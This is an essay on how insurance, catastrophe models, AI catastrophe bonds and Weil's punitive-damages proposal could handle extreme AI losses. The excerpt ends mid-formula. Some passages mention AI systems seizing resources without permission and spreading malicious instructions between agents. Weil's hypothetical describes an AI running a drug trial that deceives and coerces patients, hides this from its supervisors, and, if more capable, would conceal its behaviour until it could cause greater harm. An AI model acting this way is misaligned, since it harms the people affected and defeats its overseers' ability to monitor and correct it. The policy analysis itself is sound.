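# Insurance, catastrophe models and liability law for extreme AI risks

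## How insurance works and why extreme losses strain it

Market economies mainly use insurance and liability law to decide who pays for an accident. An insurer collects a fixed payment in advance, called a premium, and agrees to pay for certain losses. Liability law lets victims claim money, called damages, from whoever caused the harm. Insurers and courts have applied these tools to hurricanes, nuclear reactors, terrorism and cyberattacks, but lawyers, economists and insurers disagree about how well they apply to advanced AI. Some AI losses are trivial, such as the discount Air Canada had to honor after its chatbot invented a refund policy. At the other extreme are biological or chemical attacks, the collapse of critical infrastructure, and loss of human control over AI systems, which *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) calls societal-scale risks. These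 risks may account for much of the expected harm from AI, and no company could pay for losses that large.

### Premiums, pools and liability

A premium has to cover the insurer's expected loss, its running costs and a return on the capital it holds against bad years. Pooling keeps that capital small. Suppose 10,000 firms each face a 1% chance a year of a $100,000 fire. The insurer should expect about 100 claims a year, or $10 million, and if the fires are independent there will usually be between 80 and 120. If it charges each firm $1,300, it collects $13 million, and claims exceed that in only one or two years out of a thousand.

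Nearly every policy has a limit, the most the insurer will pay. The insured party or the victims bear any losses above it. Insurers also worry about moral hazard, the weaker incentive to take care once someone else will pay, and adverse selection, the tendency of the riskiest customers to be the most eager to buy. Deductibles, inspections and contract conditions help reduce both problems.

Companies buy much of their insurance because they fear lawsuits. Under a negligence rule, an injurer pays only if the victim proves carelessness, while under strict liability the injurer pays even after taking reasonable care. Strict liability is appealing for new technologies because courts don't have to decide what reasonable care would have been, and the developer bears the cost of any remaining risk.

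Both rules weaken when the injurer is judgment-proof, meaning unable to pay the damages a court could award. For example, a developer with $10 billion in assets might have a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion of harm. A safety measure that removed the risk would spare the public $1 billion in expected harm. But the developer can lose only its $10 billion, so its expected saving would be $10 million, and on financial grounds it would pay no more than that. Liability insurance narrows the gap only up to the policy limit, which is one reason for proposals to make large amounts of cover compulsory.

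### Where pooling breaks down

The fire example assumed that losses were independent. If a single cause with a 1% annual chance instead triggered all 10,000 firms' losses together, expected claims would still be $10 million a year. But the insurer would pay nothing in 99 years out of 100 and owe $1 billion in the remaining year, against $13 million of premiums. Even with weaker correlation, selling more policies reduces risk only so far. If every pair of losses has a correlation of ρ, the standard deviation of the average loss cannot fall below √ρ times that of a single policy. At a correlation of 0.1, about 32% of the single-policy standard deviation remains with 10,000 policies, compared with 1% if the losses are independent.

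Fat tails cause trouble even without correlation. A loss distribution has a fat tail when extreme events are common enough to account for much or most of the expected loss. The standard model is the Pareto distribution, in which the chance that a loss X exceeds some amount x is

P(X > x) = (m/x)^a

for any x above the minimum loss m. The exponent a is the tail index. The lower it is, the more slowly large losses become rare, and at 1 or below the average loss is infinite, so no premium would be high enough for a policy without a limit. With a limit L, the expected payout on each loss is finite:

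m + m × [(L/m)^(1−a) − 1] / (1 − a)

When a is 1, the formula becomes m × [1 + ln(L/m)]. With a minimum loss of $1 million, the results are as follows.

| Tail index a | Chance that a loss exceeds $1 billion | Expected payout with a $1 billion limit | Expected payout with a $1 trillion limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 1,000,000 | $2.0 million | $2.0 million |
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 | $7.9 million | $14.8 million |
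| 0.8 | 1 in 251 | $16 million | $75 million |
| 0.7 | 1 in 126 | $24 million | $208 million |
| 0.6 | 1 in 63 | $38 million | $626 million |

At an index of 2, raising the limit a thousandfold adds only about $1,000 to the expected payout. At 0.7, the same change raises the expected payout from about $24 million to about $208 million, and every further tenfold increase in the limit would roughly double it. The price also becomes very sensitive to small errors in the index. If an insurer knows only that the index is between 0.6 and 0.8, the expected payout at the higher limit could be anywhere from $75 million to $626 million.

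A $1 billion limit makes this risk insurable because it keeps the price finite. The policy pays the whole loss in about 125 accidents out of 126. But if such an accident could cost at most $1 trillion, the policy covers $24 million of an expected loss of $208 million, or about 12%. The insured firm bears the other 88% until its assets run out, and the victims bear whatever remains.

Spreading losses of this kind among more firms, the natural remedy, can make each firm more likely to fail. Chen, Embrechts and Wang (2022), in *An unexpected stochastic dominance*, proved that when independent Pareto losses have an infinite mean, a firm that pools its loss with others is more likely to face a loss above any given level of capital than a firm that keeps its own. If 100 firms each have $1 billion of capital and each suffers one loss with a tail index of 0.7, a firm on its own has a 0.8% chance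 of a loss larger than its capital. If all 100 share their losses equally, there is about a 3.2% chance that the total exceeds $100 billion, in which case each firm's share exceeds its capital and all 100 fail together. With sharing, a single loss must be a hundred times larger to ruin a firm, but such a loss is only 25 times rarer, and any of the 100 firms could suffer one.

No real loss is infinite, and any ceiling on losses makes the mean finite. Chen and colleagues show that their result cannot hold when the mean is finite. But a ceiling helps only if it is below what the pool can pay. For the 100 firms, the calculation still holds as long as the ceiling on a single loss is $100 billion or more, because one loss of that size exhausts the pool. *Diversification for infinite-mean Pareto models without risk aversion* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2024) extends the mathematics to bounded Pareto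 losses.

If losses have a ceiling, a large enough pool of risks would work. Ibragimov, Jaffee and Walden described the "nondiversification trap" that arises in this case in 2009. Sharing a few fat-tailed risks is worse than holding one, while sharing a great many is better, so an insurer gains nothing by entering the market first. The whole industry may stay out of a market it has enough combined capital to serve, unless a central body coordinates entry.

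### Evidence from cyber losses

Chen and colleagues note that researchers have used Pareto models with infinite means for nuclear accidents, fraud and large insurance losses. Among risks with a statistical record, cyber risk is the most similar to AI risk. Maillart and Sornette (2008), in *Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks*, measured how many personal identities each data breach exposed and found a tail index of 0.7 ± 0.1. According to *Aggregate Cyber-Risk Management in the IoT Age* (2021), their sample was 956 incidents in the United States between 2000 and 2008. The index was the same for different types and sizes of organization. With an index that low, cumulative losses grow faster than in proportion to time. Over twice as long a period, one should expect about 2.7 times as many stolen identities, because the largest breach tends to be bigger in a longer period.

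This index is for the number of identities in a breach, not the loss in dollars. A breach of a hundred times as many records may not cost a hundred times as much. If the cost grows in proportion to the number of records, the index for dollar losses is also 0.7, and the mean loss is infinite. If the cost grows only with the square root of that number, the index is 1.4, and the mean loss is finite. An insurer's pricing depends on whether the mean dollar loss is infinite, and Maillart and Sornette's figure cannot settle that.

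### What carries over to AI

The risk from shared software carries over to AI in a more concentrated form. Trout and colleagues report that three providers of foundation models (the large general-purpose models on which other companies build products) account for over 80% of deployments, so a defect in one provider's model can reach thousands of policyholders at once. The same model may be used in hiring, lending, medical and legal software at companies that have nothing else in common. An insurer that has spread its business over those industries may in effect hold one very large policy, like the insurer of the 10,000 firms with a single cause of loss. Ordinary automation can cause the same problem on a smaller scale. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) gives the example of a miscalibrated vision system on a production line that passes an entire defective run, leading to thousands of identical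 claims instead of one.

Using the data-breach tail index of 0.7 for AI would be a guess, because a breach can expose only the records that an organization holds, whereas AI accidents could cause deaths and physical damage with no comparable bound. Cyber insurers mostly worry about outside attackers, and they can often judge a customer's defenses from public data. AI products also fail without an attacker, through bias or invented facts, and outsiders find these failures much harder to predict.

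AI systems also improve quickly. According to Trout and colleagues, the length of task that AI agents can complete on their own doubles roughly every four months, so loss data from two years ago describe a very different product. They propose that insurers test systems directly before selling cover, much as cyber insurers can hire people to attack a client's network. This should work well for frequent failures but is weaker for rare, extreme ones, because a thousand test runs without a failure rule out only failure rates above about 0.3%, at the usual 95% confidence.

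### Berliner's nine criteria

Insurers have a standard checklist for deciding whether they can cover a new risk. Baruch Berliner, an actuary at the reinsurer Swiss Re, published it in 1982. The Geneva Association (2025), the insurance industry's international think tank, applied the checklist to generative AI and found that its risks violate three of the criteria outright.

| Criterion | What insurers need | Difficulty with generative AI |
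|---|---|---|
| Randomness | Losses that occur by chance | Hard to judge without systematic validation |
| Maximum possible loss | An amount the insurer can survive | Violation: failures can spread across industries |
| Average loss | A moderate amount | Violation: single incidents can be very costly |
| Loss frequency | Enough similar losses to estimate a rate | Little data so far, and very varied uses |
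| Information asymmetry | Customers who know little that the insurer does not | Violation: insurers struggle to verify safeguards |
| Premiums | A price that covers losses and that buyers can afford | Uncertainty raises the price, especially for small firms |
| Coverage limits | Limits high enough for buyers | Insurers hesitate to offer high ones |
| Public policy | Cover that society accepts | Harmful or biased content may conflict with social norms |
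| Legal permissibility | Cover that fits settled law | Copyright, liability and AI law are still changing |

CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a report from a Washington think tank, gives two conflicting versions of this assessment. Its main text lists three criteria as failed, five as under strain and one as satisfied. Its key judgments list loss frequency instead of average loss among the three failed criteria, and describe all six others as at risk. The Geneva Association's own summary agrees with the main text, naming maximum loss, average loss and information asymmetry as the failed criteria. The Geneva Association is fairly relaxed about loss frequency and expects enough losses in the medium term for insurers to learn from. It also describes its ratings as subjective.

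CSIS considers information asymmetry the most fundamental failure, and argues that the others become easier to fix once insurers can see which models their customers run and how they control them. That seems right for everyday business claims. Losses already range from the 812 Canadian dollars that Air Canada's chatbot cost the airline to Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement, and better records would help insurers understand why they vary so much. The argument is much less convincing for extreme losses. An audit may lower the probability of a catastrophe, but it adds no capital to pay for one. Insurers also lack data on how often AI catastrophes occur, and waiting for it is no solution, because the catastrophes needed to estimate a rate would be a worse problem than inaccurate pricing.

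### How insurers have responded

Most AI cover today is "silent", meaning that older policies pay for AI losses because they don't exclude them. Trout and colleagues report that over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was silent in March 2026. Insurers are now preparing to withdraw this cover. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard policy wording in the United States, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. The broadest, form CG 40 47, removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury "arising out of" the technology from general liability policies. More than 60 property and casualty insurers filed for AI exclusions during 2026, according to CSIS, and state regulators had approved over 80% of such requests by April.

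Approval allows an insurer to use an exclusion but doesn't require it to. AIG, one of the companies that filed, has said it has no current plans to use its exclusion. *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) reports that nobody will know how widely insurers apply the new wording until policies come up for renewal.

A few specialists sell insurance that explicitly covers AI. Munich Re examines a customer's model and bases the price on its error rate, and some of its policies pay for the customer's own losses without requiring a lawsuit. The highest limits in this market are $25–50 million per customer, according to CSIS. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, can buy somewhat more. OpenAI reportedly has cover of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks, a fifth of what Anthropic agreed to pay in its copyright settlement.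 Both companies have reportedly considered captives, which are insurance subsidiaries that a company funds itself. A captive sets money aside for claims but brings in little outside money unless it buys reinsurance. Developers also pass risk on by contract. OpenAI's standard business terms cap its liability to a customer at the previous twelve months of fees, with an exception for intellectual property claims.

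In the prospectus for its stock market listing, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on October 26, Anthropic disclosed that its policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" for liabilities from AI incidents, as reported in Zeballos-Roig's *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'* (2026). It added that a single insurer, or even the whole industry, may lack the capacity or expertise to cover the harm from a severe incident, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). A prospectus has to list remote dangers, so the warning is weak evidence of how likely such an incident is. According to Trout and colleagues, catastrophes costing in the low tens of billions of dollars would strain private insurers without exceeding their capacity, but private markets can hardly insure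 losses beyond that range.

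## Catastrophe models, reinsurance and catastrophe bonds

Hurricane insurers also lack a long record of the losses that could ruin them. A stretch of coast may see only one or two great storms in a century, and people keep building on it between storms. Insurers therefore price this risk with catastrophe models, which simulate thousands of possible years instead of averaging past claims. Reinsurers and bond investors use the same models to decide what to charge for taking on part of the loss.

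### How a catastrophe model works

A catastrophe model starts with the hazard, a list of possible events and the chance of each in a given year. It then adds the exposure, the insured buildings or businesses that an event could reach, and estimates their vulnerability, the damage each would suffer. Finally, it applies the financial terms of the policies (deductibles, limits and exclusions) to calculate how much of the damage the insurer pays.

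Suppose there is a 1% chance each year of a faulty update to a widely used AI model, and an insurer has 4,000 customers that use it. If the faulty update occurs, a quarter of them lose $2 million each, a total of $2 billion. If each policy has a limit of $1 million, the insurer owes $1 billion. If the policies exclude failures at an outside model provider, it owes nothing.

By repeating this for many events, a modeler can work out the yearly chance of exceeding any given loss. The table gives a simplified example with four invented events, showing losses before any policy terms are applied.

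| Event | Chance per year | Loss | Expected loss per year | Chance per year of a loss at least this large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day-long outage at a model provider | 5% | $200 million | $10 million | 6.2% |
| Faulty model update | 1% | $2 billion | $20 million | 1.3% |
| Self-spreading attack on AI agents | 0.3% | $10 billion | $30 million | 0.31% |
| Collapse of critical infrastructure | 0.01% | $1 trillion | $100 million | 0.01% |

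The 1-in-100-year loss is the amount that losses have a 1% chance of exceeding in a year. For the 1-in-250-year loss, the chance is 0.4%. Both are $2 billion here, because the chance of a larger loss is only 0.31%. Insurers use these figures to decide how much capital to hold and how much reinsurance to buy.

If the chance of the self-spreading attack were 0.5% instead of 0.3%, the 1-in-250-year loss would rise to $10 billion, and nobody has the data to tell those two rates apart. At either rate, an insurer could delete the infrastructure collapse from the model and still report the same 1-in-250-year loss, although the collapse accounts for over 60% of the expected loss.

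### Missing data for AI

Modelers can already list many of the hazards. Trout and colleagues name outages at the three cloud companies that supply about 60% of the computing behind AI agents, malicious instructions that spread from agent to agent, and feedback loops between different companies' agents, like those that cause flash crashes in stock markets. A single court ruling could also widen liability for thousands of policyholders at once. Except for outages, there is almost no record from which to estimate how often these events happen. Trout and colleagues think that at most fifty people worldwide study failures among interacting agents full-time.

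Event frequencies can also change suddenly when a developer releases a new AI model. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, can find and exploit software flaws on its own. The Casualty Actuarial Society's *Does Project Glasswing Expose P&C Industry's Glass Jaw?* suggests that actuaries revisit the frequencies in their catastrophe models as a result.

Exposure should be easier, since it mostly requires good record keeping. According to the reference site Insurer Brain, cyber modelers already map which companies share software vendors and cloud platforms. But according to Trout and colleagues, nobody systematically tracks how many AI agents depend on the same model providers, tools and data sources. One failure can also lead to claims under several kinds of policy. In September 2026, the insurer AXA XL and the consultancy S-RM published four AI loss scenarios: a deepfake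 payment fraud, a data breach, a defective output that harms a third party, and an outage at a critical provider. Hinton (2026) points out in *One AI Failure, Four Policies* that their report says each scenario involves different policies but doesn't specify which. An insurer whose departments count their exposure separately could easily overlook its total exposure to a single failure.

To estimate vulnerability, hurricane modelers can use engineers' wind-tunnel tests of houses. The damage from an AI failure depends heavily on backups. Most companies that build AI applications keep a second model provider ready, so an outage might do little harm. A faulty model could do much more harm, because an agent may keep producing plausible but wrong results, and its owner would have no reason to switch.

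The closest published models cover AI as a tool for attackers. CyberCube's *Cyber Insurance in the Age of Claude Mythos* (2026) describes a setting in the company's cyber catastrophe model that raises the frequency of attacks to represent a period when they are easier to carry out. CyberCube also estimates a 25% chance that a year's claims will exceed an insurer's plan by 10% of premiums, and a 10% chance that they will exceed it by 20%. Modeling of failures in AI systems themselves has barely begun. CyberCube's *AI Demands New Approach to Cyber Underwriting* (2026) urges modelers to start including dependence on shared computing, cloud and model providers. Trout and colleagues want modeling firms to publish AI scenarios with 1-in-100 and 1-in-250-year losses.

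Such scenarios would rest heavily on judgment, as cyber scenarios still do. The American Academy of Actuaries' *The Economic Impact of Extreme Cyber Risks* calls it nearly impossible to estimate extreme losses from past events alone, partly because victims hide them. Insurance Journal (2019) reported on a model whose costliest scenario was widespread data loss through a leading operating system. The modeled frequency was less than once in 300 years, so an insurer preparing only for a 1-in-250-year loss could leave that scenario out.

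### Insurers' record with rare losses

Insurers have covered other dangers despite having little data on them. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) reviewed how well they priced the risks of cyberattacks, nuclear accidents, terrorism and pandemics. Trout, who also led the 2026 report, works at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an AI insurer that would benefit if policymakers trusted insurers to price AI risk. The company did not fund the 2025 study.

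In 2017 the WannaCry cyberattack caused about $60 million in insured losses, and NotPetya caused about $3 billion. Yet cyber insurers' loss ratio, the share of premiums they pay out in claims, was only 32.4% that year, lower than in previous years. Trout concludes that insurers had successfully priced in such attacks, but also says that a ratio below 40% suggests overpricing. Much of the NotPetya loss also fell on insurers outside the cyber market. The drug company Merck claimed $1.4 billion, almost half of the total, under its property policies.

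Trout blames a later surge in cyber claims, in 2020 and 2021, on criminals who exploited the rush to remote work during the pandemic. CyberCube blames ransomware for a 30-point rise in loss ratios in 2019, before the pandemic. If CyberCube is right, insurers misjudged a danger they knew well. Both use data from the same association of US insurance regulators but date the jump differently, so the episode is weak evidence either way.

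Insurers' record on nuclear risk looks more impressive. A 1981 study calculated that their premiums implied one serious accident per 400 reactor-years. The US government's 1975 study had estimated one per 20,000, a rate 50 times lower. A 1992 review of actual accidents found the insurers' figure more accurate. However, the 1981 study appeared two years after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, and insurers may have learned from that accident instead of predicting it. Premiums also include a margin for uncertainty. If three quarters of the premium was margin that the study counted as expected loss, the implied rate would fall to one per 1,600, which is still far closer to the insurers' original figure than to the government's.

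Before September 11, 2001, American insurers included terrorism in ordinary commercial policies at no extra charge. The attacks cost them $32.5 billion. Many then excluded terrorism or raised prices steeply, and Chicago's O'Hare airport had to pay more than 275 times as much per dollar of cover. Life insurers, which model pandemics and hold capital against them, coped fairly well with Covid. But insurers that sold business interruption cover, which replaces income when a firm has to close, had not foreseen long lockdowns. Many thought their policies excluded pandemics, but they lost in court.

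Trout argues that insurers price dangers competently once they recognize them, even with poor data, and fail when a danger never occurred to them. This distinction is hard to apply in advance. Terrorists had caused losses of hundreds of millions of dollars before 2001, and life insurers had pandemic models long before 2020. Insurers' failure to charge for these dangers does not show that they hadn't recognized them.

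Policy terms could explain much of the same record. Cyber insurers use exclusions and low limits for catastrophic scenarios, and the American nuclear insurance pool has barely raised its maximum cover in real terms since 1957. In the terrorism and business interruption cases, insurers had no exclusion or one that failed. An insurer that recognizes a danger will usually limit its exposure too, so a handful of cases can't separate the two explanations. Insurers now recognize AI catastrophes, and this record gives some reason to think they could price a policy with a limit, but it provides little evidence about losses above the limit.

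### Reinsurance

Insurers limit their losses by buying reinsurance, usually in layers. For example, an insurer might pay the first $50 million of any catastrophe, while one reinsurer pays the next $100 million and a group of others pays the next $350 million. In a $300 million catastrophe, the insurer pays $50 million, the first reinsurer pays $100 million and the group pays $150 million. In a $2 billion catastrophe, the reinsurers pay their full $450 million and the insurer pays the other $1.55 billion. Reinsurers can also buy reinsurance, called retrocession.

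Reinsurers can afford these promises because they cover different dangers on different continents. The same capital can back policies for Florida hurricanes and Japanese earthquakes, which rarely strike in the same year. The broker Aon put global reinsurance capital at a record $800 billion in mid-2026, including $144.5 billion of "alternative" capital from catastrophe bonds and similar investments (Jimenez-Sanchez, 2026, *Record $800bn reinsurance capital offers insurers growth opportunities heading into 1.1*). Gallagher Re's *Reinsurance Market Report* (2026) gives a lower total of $688 billion. A $1 trillion AI catastrophe would exceed either total, so reinsurers could not pay for all of it even if they left nothing for other policyholders. It would probably also shrink their capital, since insurers hold investments that would lose value in an AI-driven crash.

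Catastrophe bonds bring in money from hedge funds and other investors outside the insurance industry. The market reached $65.6 billion at the end of June 2026 (Reinsurance News, 2026) and had passed $66 billion by November (Evans, 2026, *Cat bond issuance hits $20bn at fastest pace in 2026*). Investors hand over the full amount of cover in advance, so the insured party doesn't have to worry about investors defaulting. But this makes the bonds expensive, because money locked up for one bond cannot back other policies at the same time. Trout and colleagues estimate that catastrophe bonds provide only about 0.5% of cyber cover.

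### The AI catastrophe bond

Reti and Weil proposed extending catastrophe bonds to AI in *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (AI Frontiers, January 2026). A frontier developer would issue the bond through a special purpose vehicle, a company with no other business. Investors might put in $100 million, which the company would hold in safe assets. Each year the developer would pay the investors a coupon, much like an insurance premium. If a defined AI disaster occurred, some or all of the $100 million would go toward paying for the harm. Otherwise the investors would get it back when the bond matured.

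Part of the coupon would depend on a Catastrophic Risk Index, an independent score of each developer's safety practices, so safer developers would pay less. Reti and Weil think an industry consortium or standards body could build the index from the work of existing evaluators, such as METR and Apollo Research. Developers would have to publish risk data and accept outside audits so that investors could check the score.

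To estimate the price, Reti and Weil assume that investors lose an average of 2% of their money a year and require an extra four to six times that amount for taking the risk:

2% + (4 to 6) × 2% = 10% to 14%

If five developers each paid $10 million a year, their $50 million would support $500 million of cover at a 10% coupon, or about $357 million at 14%. The 2% figure is a guess, and the amount of cover depends heavily on it.

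| Assumed expected loss per year | Coupon | Cover for $50 million a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5–7% | $714 million–$1 billion |
| 2% | 10–14% | $357–500 million |
| 5% | 25–35% | $143–200 million |

Even $500 million would cover only 0.05% of a $1 trillion loss. To cover the whole loss at the same rates, developers would have to pay $100–140 billion a year, and investors would have to lock up about 15 times as much money as the catastrophe bond market holds today. Reti and Weil describe their estimate as a floor. They think regulation and wider participation could expand the market to $3–5 billion within years, which would still cover at most 0.5% of the loss.

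Investors have been slow to take on other man-made catastrophes. The first catastrophe bond to cover terrorism in the United States came in 2026, almost 25 years after the September 11 attacks, and gave AXA XL $67.5 million of protection (Evans 2026, *AXA XL's new catastrophe bond*). Beazley, an insurer with an unusually large cyber catastrophe bond program, had $670 million of these bonds by December 2025 (Gallin 2025, *Beazley closes $300m cyber catastrophe bond*). An AI market of $3–5 billion would be several times larger than Beazley's program.

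### When an AI bond would pay

Reti and Weil consider three triggers. The first is a court award of damages, which is accurate but could take years. The second is a measurable event, such as an AI system gaining control of more than a certain amount of resources without permission. This would be fast, but someone has to decide in advance which measurements indicate a catastrophe. The third is total AI-related losses across the industry, which avoids disputes about which developer was responsible but weakens each developer's incentive to be careful. The safety index would restore some of that incentive.

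The World Bank's pandemic bonds show that bonds with measurable triggers can pay late or not at all. The bank sold $320 million of them in 2017 to provide emergency money for poor countries. Ebola then killed more than 2,000 people in the Democratic Republic of the Congo between 2018 and 2020, but the bonds paid nothing because the terms also required at least 20 deaths in a second country. The bonds did pay for Covid, but only in April 2020, after the virus had spread around the world, because the terms required at least twelve weeks to pass from the start of an outbreak. Together with related contracts, they provided about $196 million. Trout and colleagues put the health-related losses from Covid in the United States alone at over $10 trillion, about 50,000 times as much. Epidemiologists also had far more experience counting deaths from infectious disease than anyone has measuring dangerous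 behavior by AI systems.

Beazley's latest cyber bond avoids this problem by basing its payout on the insurer's actual losses from a single event, as the trade news site Artemis describes. This works because an insurer can add up its claims, whereas a developer would have to wait for lawsuits, which could easily outlast a three-year bond like Beazley's. Reti and Weil suggest a compromise in which the investors' money goes into escrow after a measurable event and a court later decides whether to release it. This would stop investors from withdrawing their money, but victims would still have to wait for the court, and investors would want a higher coupon to accept the risk of a long freeze.

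Single-event terms also leave gaps in insurers' cover. The investment manager Man Group expects these terms, along with high loss thresholds, to shield holders of existing cyber bonds from the effects of more capable AI, according to Artemis (2026). The same terms leave insurers with the cost of many separate AI-assisted attacks, even if they add up to a catastrophe.

### Pricing and incentives

A 2% expected loss is ordinary for this market, where most new catastrophe bonds fall between 1% and 3% (Evans, 2026, *Cat bond market breadth expands*). For a hurricane bond, a catastrophe model estimates the expected loss, and the issuer can raise or lower the loss threshold until the bond reaches the level of risk that investors want. Nobody can yet do this for AI. The insurer AXIS sold a cyber bond in 2023 that paid 9.75% a year above a money market fund (Insurance Journal, 2023), and CyberCube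 modeled the risk. Investors might well demand more than 10–14% for AI, because they would have no comparable model.

Reti and Weil answer that a failure to sell the bonds would suggest that the risk is higher than developers or regulators assume. But investors might also stay away because they don't trust the trigger, or because the developer knows far more about its systems than they do. Trout and colleagues, who include Weil, make this second point and conclude that investors would still need costly risk assessments, and that bonds cannot replace safety standards, underwriting and audits. Bond issuance can also be weak for reasons unrelated to the danger. In the first eight months of 2026, nobody issued a new cyber catastrophe bond in the main market for large investors, and Evans (2026), in *ILS will return to the cyber conversation in time*, attributes this to wider conditions in insurance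 and reinsurance.

Hurricane bonds also appeal to investors because hurricanes have little to do with the stock market, whereas a serious AI disaster would probably cause AI shares to fall just as the bondholders lost their money. Reti and Weil reply that investors could bet against technology shares while collecting the coupon. This should work for some hedge funds, but the hedge loses money whenever those shares rise, so the coupon would have to cover those losses too.

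The most serious objection is that the coupon is a poor measure of the risk of the worst catastrophes. An investor with $1 million in the bond can lose only $1 million, whether the disaster costs $1 billion or $1 trillion, so the coupon reflects the chance of a payout and almost nothing about how much worse the disaster could get. Investors also have no financial reason to charge more for a catastrophe that would leave no functioning markets, since their money would be worthless with or without the bond.

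Reti and Weil argue that the safety index would also make extinction-level disasters less likely by rewarding better safety practices. That is plausible where large and extreme accidents share causes, but the reward is small. On $100 million of cover, a developer that improved its score enough to cut its coupon from 14% to 10% would save $4 million a year. Reti and Weil say frontier developers already spend hundreds of millions of dollars a year on safety research and compliance.

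## Weil's proposal: punitive damages for catastrophes that cannot be compensated

An insurer or bond investor charges only for losses it might have to pay. Gabriel Weil, the law professor who co-wrote the bond proposal, also has a plan to charge developers for larger losses. *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Weil, 2024) proposes that when an AI system causes a small accident that could have been a catastrophe, the developer should compensate the victims for their injuries and also pay them punitive damages based on the harm it risked but did not cause.

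### The argument

AI developers put risk on people who neither make nor buy their products. In Filan's interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), Weil gave the example of a system with a 50% chance of earning its developer $100 billion and a one-in-a-million chance of destroying the world. The developer's expected gain is $50 billion. If each of 8 billion lives is valued at $10 million, about the figure US regulators use, the expected harm is $80 billion. The expected harm exceeds the expected gain, but the gamble still benefits the developer because it bears almost none of the harm.

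Compensation cannot correct this if, as Weil believes, most of the expected harm is non-compensable. After human extinction, nobody could sue. A smaller catastrophe could leave no working courts, or lead to damages too large for any company or insurer to pay. The threshold for damages too large to pay is unclear. Weil's paper set it at $1 trillion, but Weil told Filan that insurance policies cover at most around $10 billion. Courts could start with a low threshold and raise it for any developer that proves it can buy more cover.

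The plan therefore depends on warning shots, which are smaller accidents that happen before a possible catastrophe and share causes with it. Weil imagines an AI system that runs a clinical trial of a risky drug. It cannot recruit enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part, and it doesn't tell its human supervisors. Some patients become ill and sue. The developer is lucky that the system's goal was only to finish a drug trial. A system with larger goals might have hidden its behavior until it could do far more damage.

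Weil also assumes that precautions against the smaller accident would reduce the risk of the larger one. In the drug trial example, better tests for deception would plausibly reduce both risks. *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (Weil 2026) gives a real example, a July 2026 breach involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face. The breach exposed weakened safeguards and failed containment, which Weil expects the worst catastrophes to involve too. The plan's effect on safety depends on how much the causes of smaller and larger accidents overlap, and one breach is evidence of some overlap but not of how much.

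### The case for and against strict liability

Under a negligence rule, the patients would have to name a reasonable precaution that would have prevented their injuries, which is hard when nobody knows how to make advanced AI reliably safe. Courts also tend to judge only how carefully an activity was carried out. After a road accident, they ask whether the driver was speeding or drunk, not whether the trip was worth the risk to pedestrians. Weil expects courts to be equally reluctant to ask whether a developer should have built a system at all. Plaintiffs face a similar obstacle under product liability law, because they usually have to show that a reasonable alternative design would have prevented the harm.

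Weil wants courts to apply strict liability instead, as they do to activities they consider abnormally dangerous. An activity qualifies if it is uncommon and creates a highly significant risk even when everyone takes reasonable care. *Your AI Breaks It?* compares frontier AI development to blasting with dynamite. Weil thinks the evidence supports classifying advanced AI as abnormally dangerous, but admits that doing so for any software project would be "a substantial doctrinal innovation."

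Geistfeld (2026) objects in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* that strict liability could hurt the people it is meant to protect. Many accident victims already have health insurance. If a company's liability insurer also covers their injuries, customers pay for two sets of insurance, one of them through higher prices. If strict liability prevented $30 million of injuries a year but added $50 million to the cost of insurance, the public would be worse off. This objection is strong for everyday accidents but weaker for catastrophes, where the possible safety benefit is much larger and victims' own insurance is less likely to be enough.

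A bill limited to catastrophes would avoid most of the duplication. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, published such a bill for state legislatures in July 2026. According to the institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), developers would be strictly liable if a frontier model killed at least 100 people, seriously injured at least 500, caused $1 billion or more in property damage, or significantly disrupted critical infrastructure. The bill covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Companies that only use the models or adapt them for customers would be exempt, and developers could not use contracts to make them pay. A developer that released its model's weights, the numbers needed to run or modify it, would remain liable for foreseeable catastrophes for five years.

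These thresholds would exclude many of the accidents that Weil's plan relies on. His hypothetical case of a few hundred patients with health problems might not qualify. The institute's summary of the bill also lists no punitive damages for unrealized risk, so a developer would still have little financial reason to prevent harm that exceeds its assets and insurance.

### Punitive damages without recklessness

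US courts generally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness. Weil would make them available even when a developer took reasonable care. His reason is that if compensation covers only part of the harm a company should expect to cause, the company will take too little care, whatever its state of mind.

The economists Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell made a similar argument in 1998 about companies that escape some lawsuits. If a company has to pay for only one in four of its $100,000 accidents, it should pay $400,000 when it loses, of which $300,000 is punitive. Courts have not adopted this rule. Multiplying damages also cannot work for extinction, because nobody could successfully sue afterward. Weil instead proposes collecting the money after a different, smaller accident.

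Weil told Filan that courts are unlikely to drop the recklessness requirement, and that when legislatures change liability law, they almost always restrict lawsuits. In April 2026 OpenAI supported an Illinois bill that would restrict lawsuits over large AI harms, including those that kill or seriously injure 100 people or cause $1 billion in property damage. The bill would protect developers that had published safety reports and had not acted intentionally or recklessly, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026).

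Wrongful death law would also need to change. In almost every state, relatives can sue for what they lost through a death, but nobody can sue for the value of the victim's life to the victim. Taken literally, this rule would make the damages for a quick and painless extinction zero, since no relatives would survive. Weil doubts that courts would apply the rule so literally but would prefer legislatures to fix it.

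### The formula

In a forum post, *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, Weil gives a formula for the punitive damages that each plaintiff receives:

S = N × (CP/CT) × (EP/EA)

- S is the plaintiff's punitive damages.
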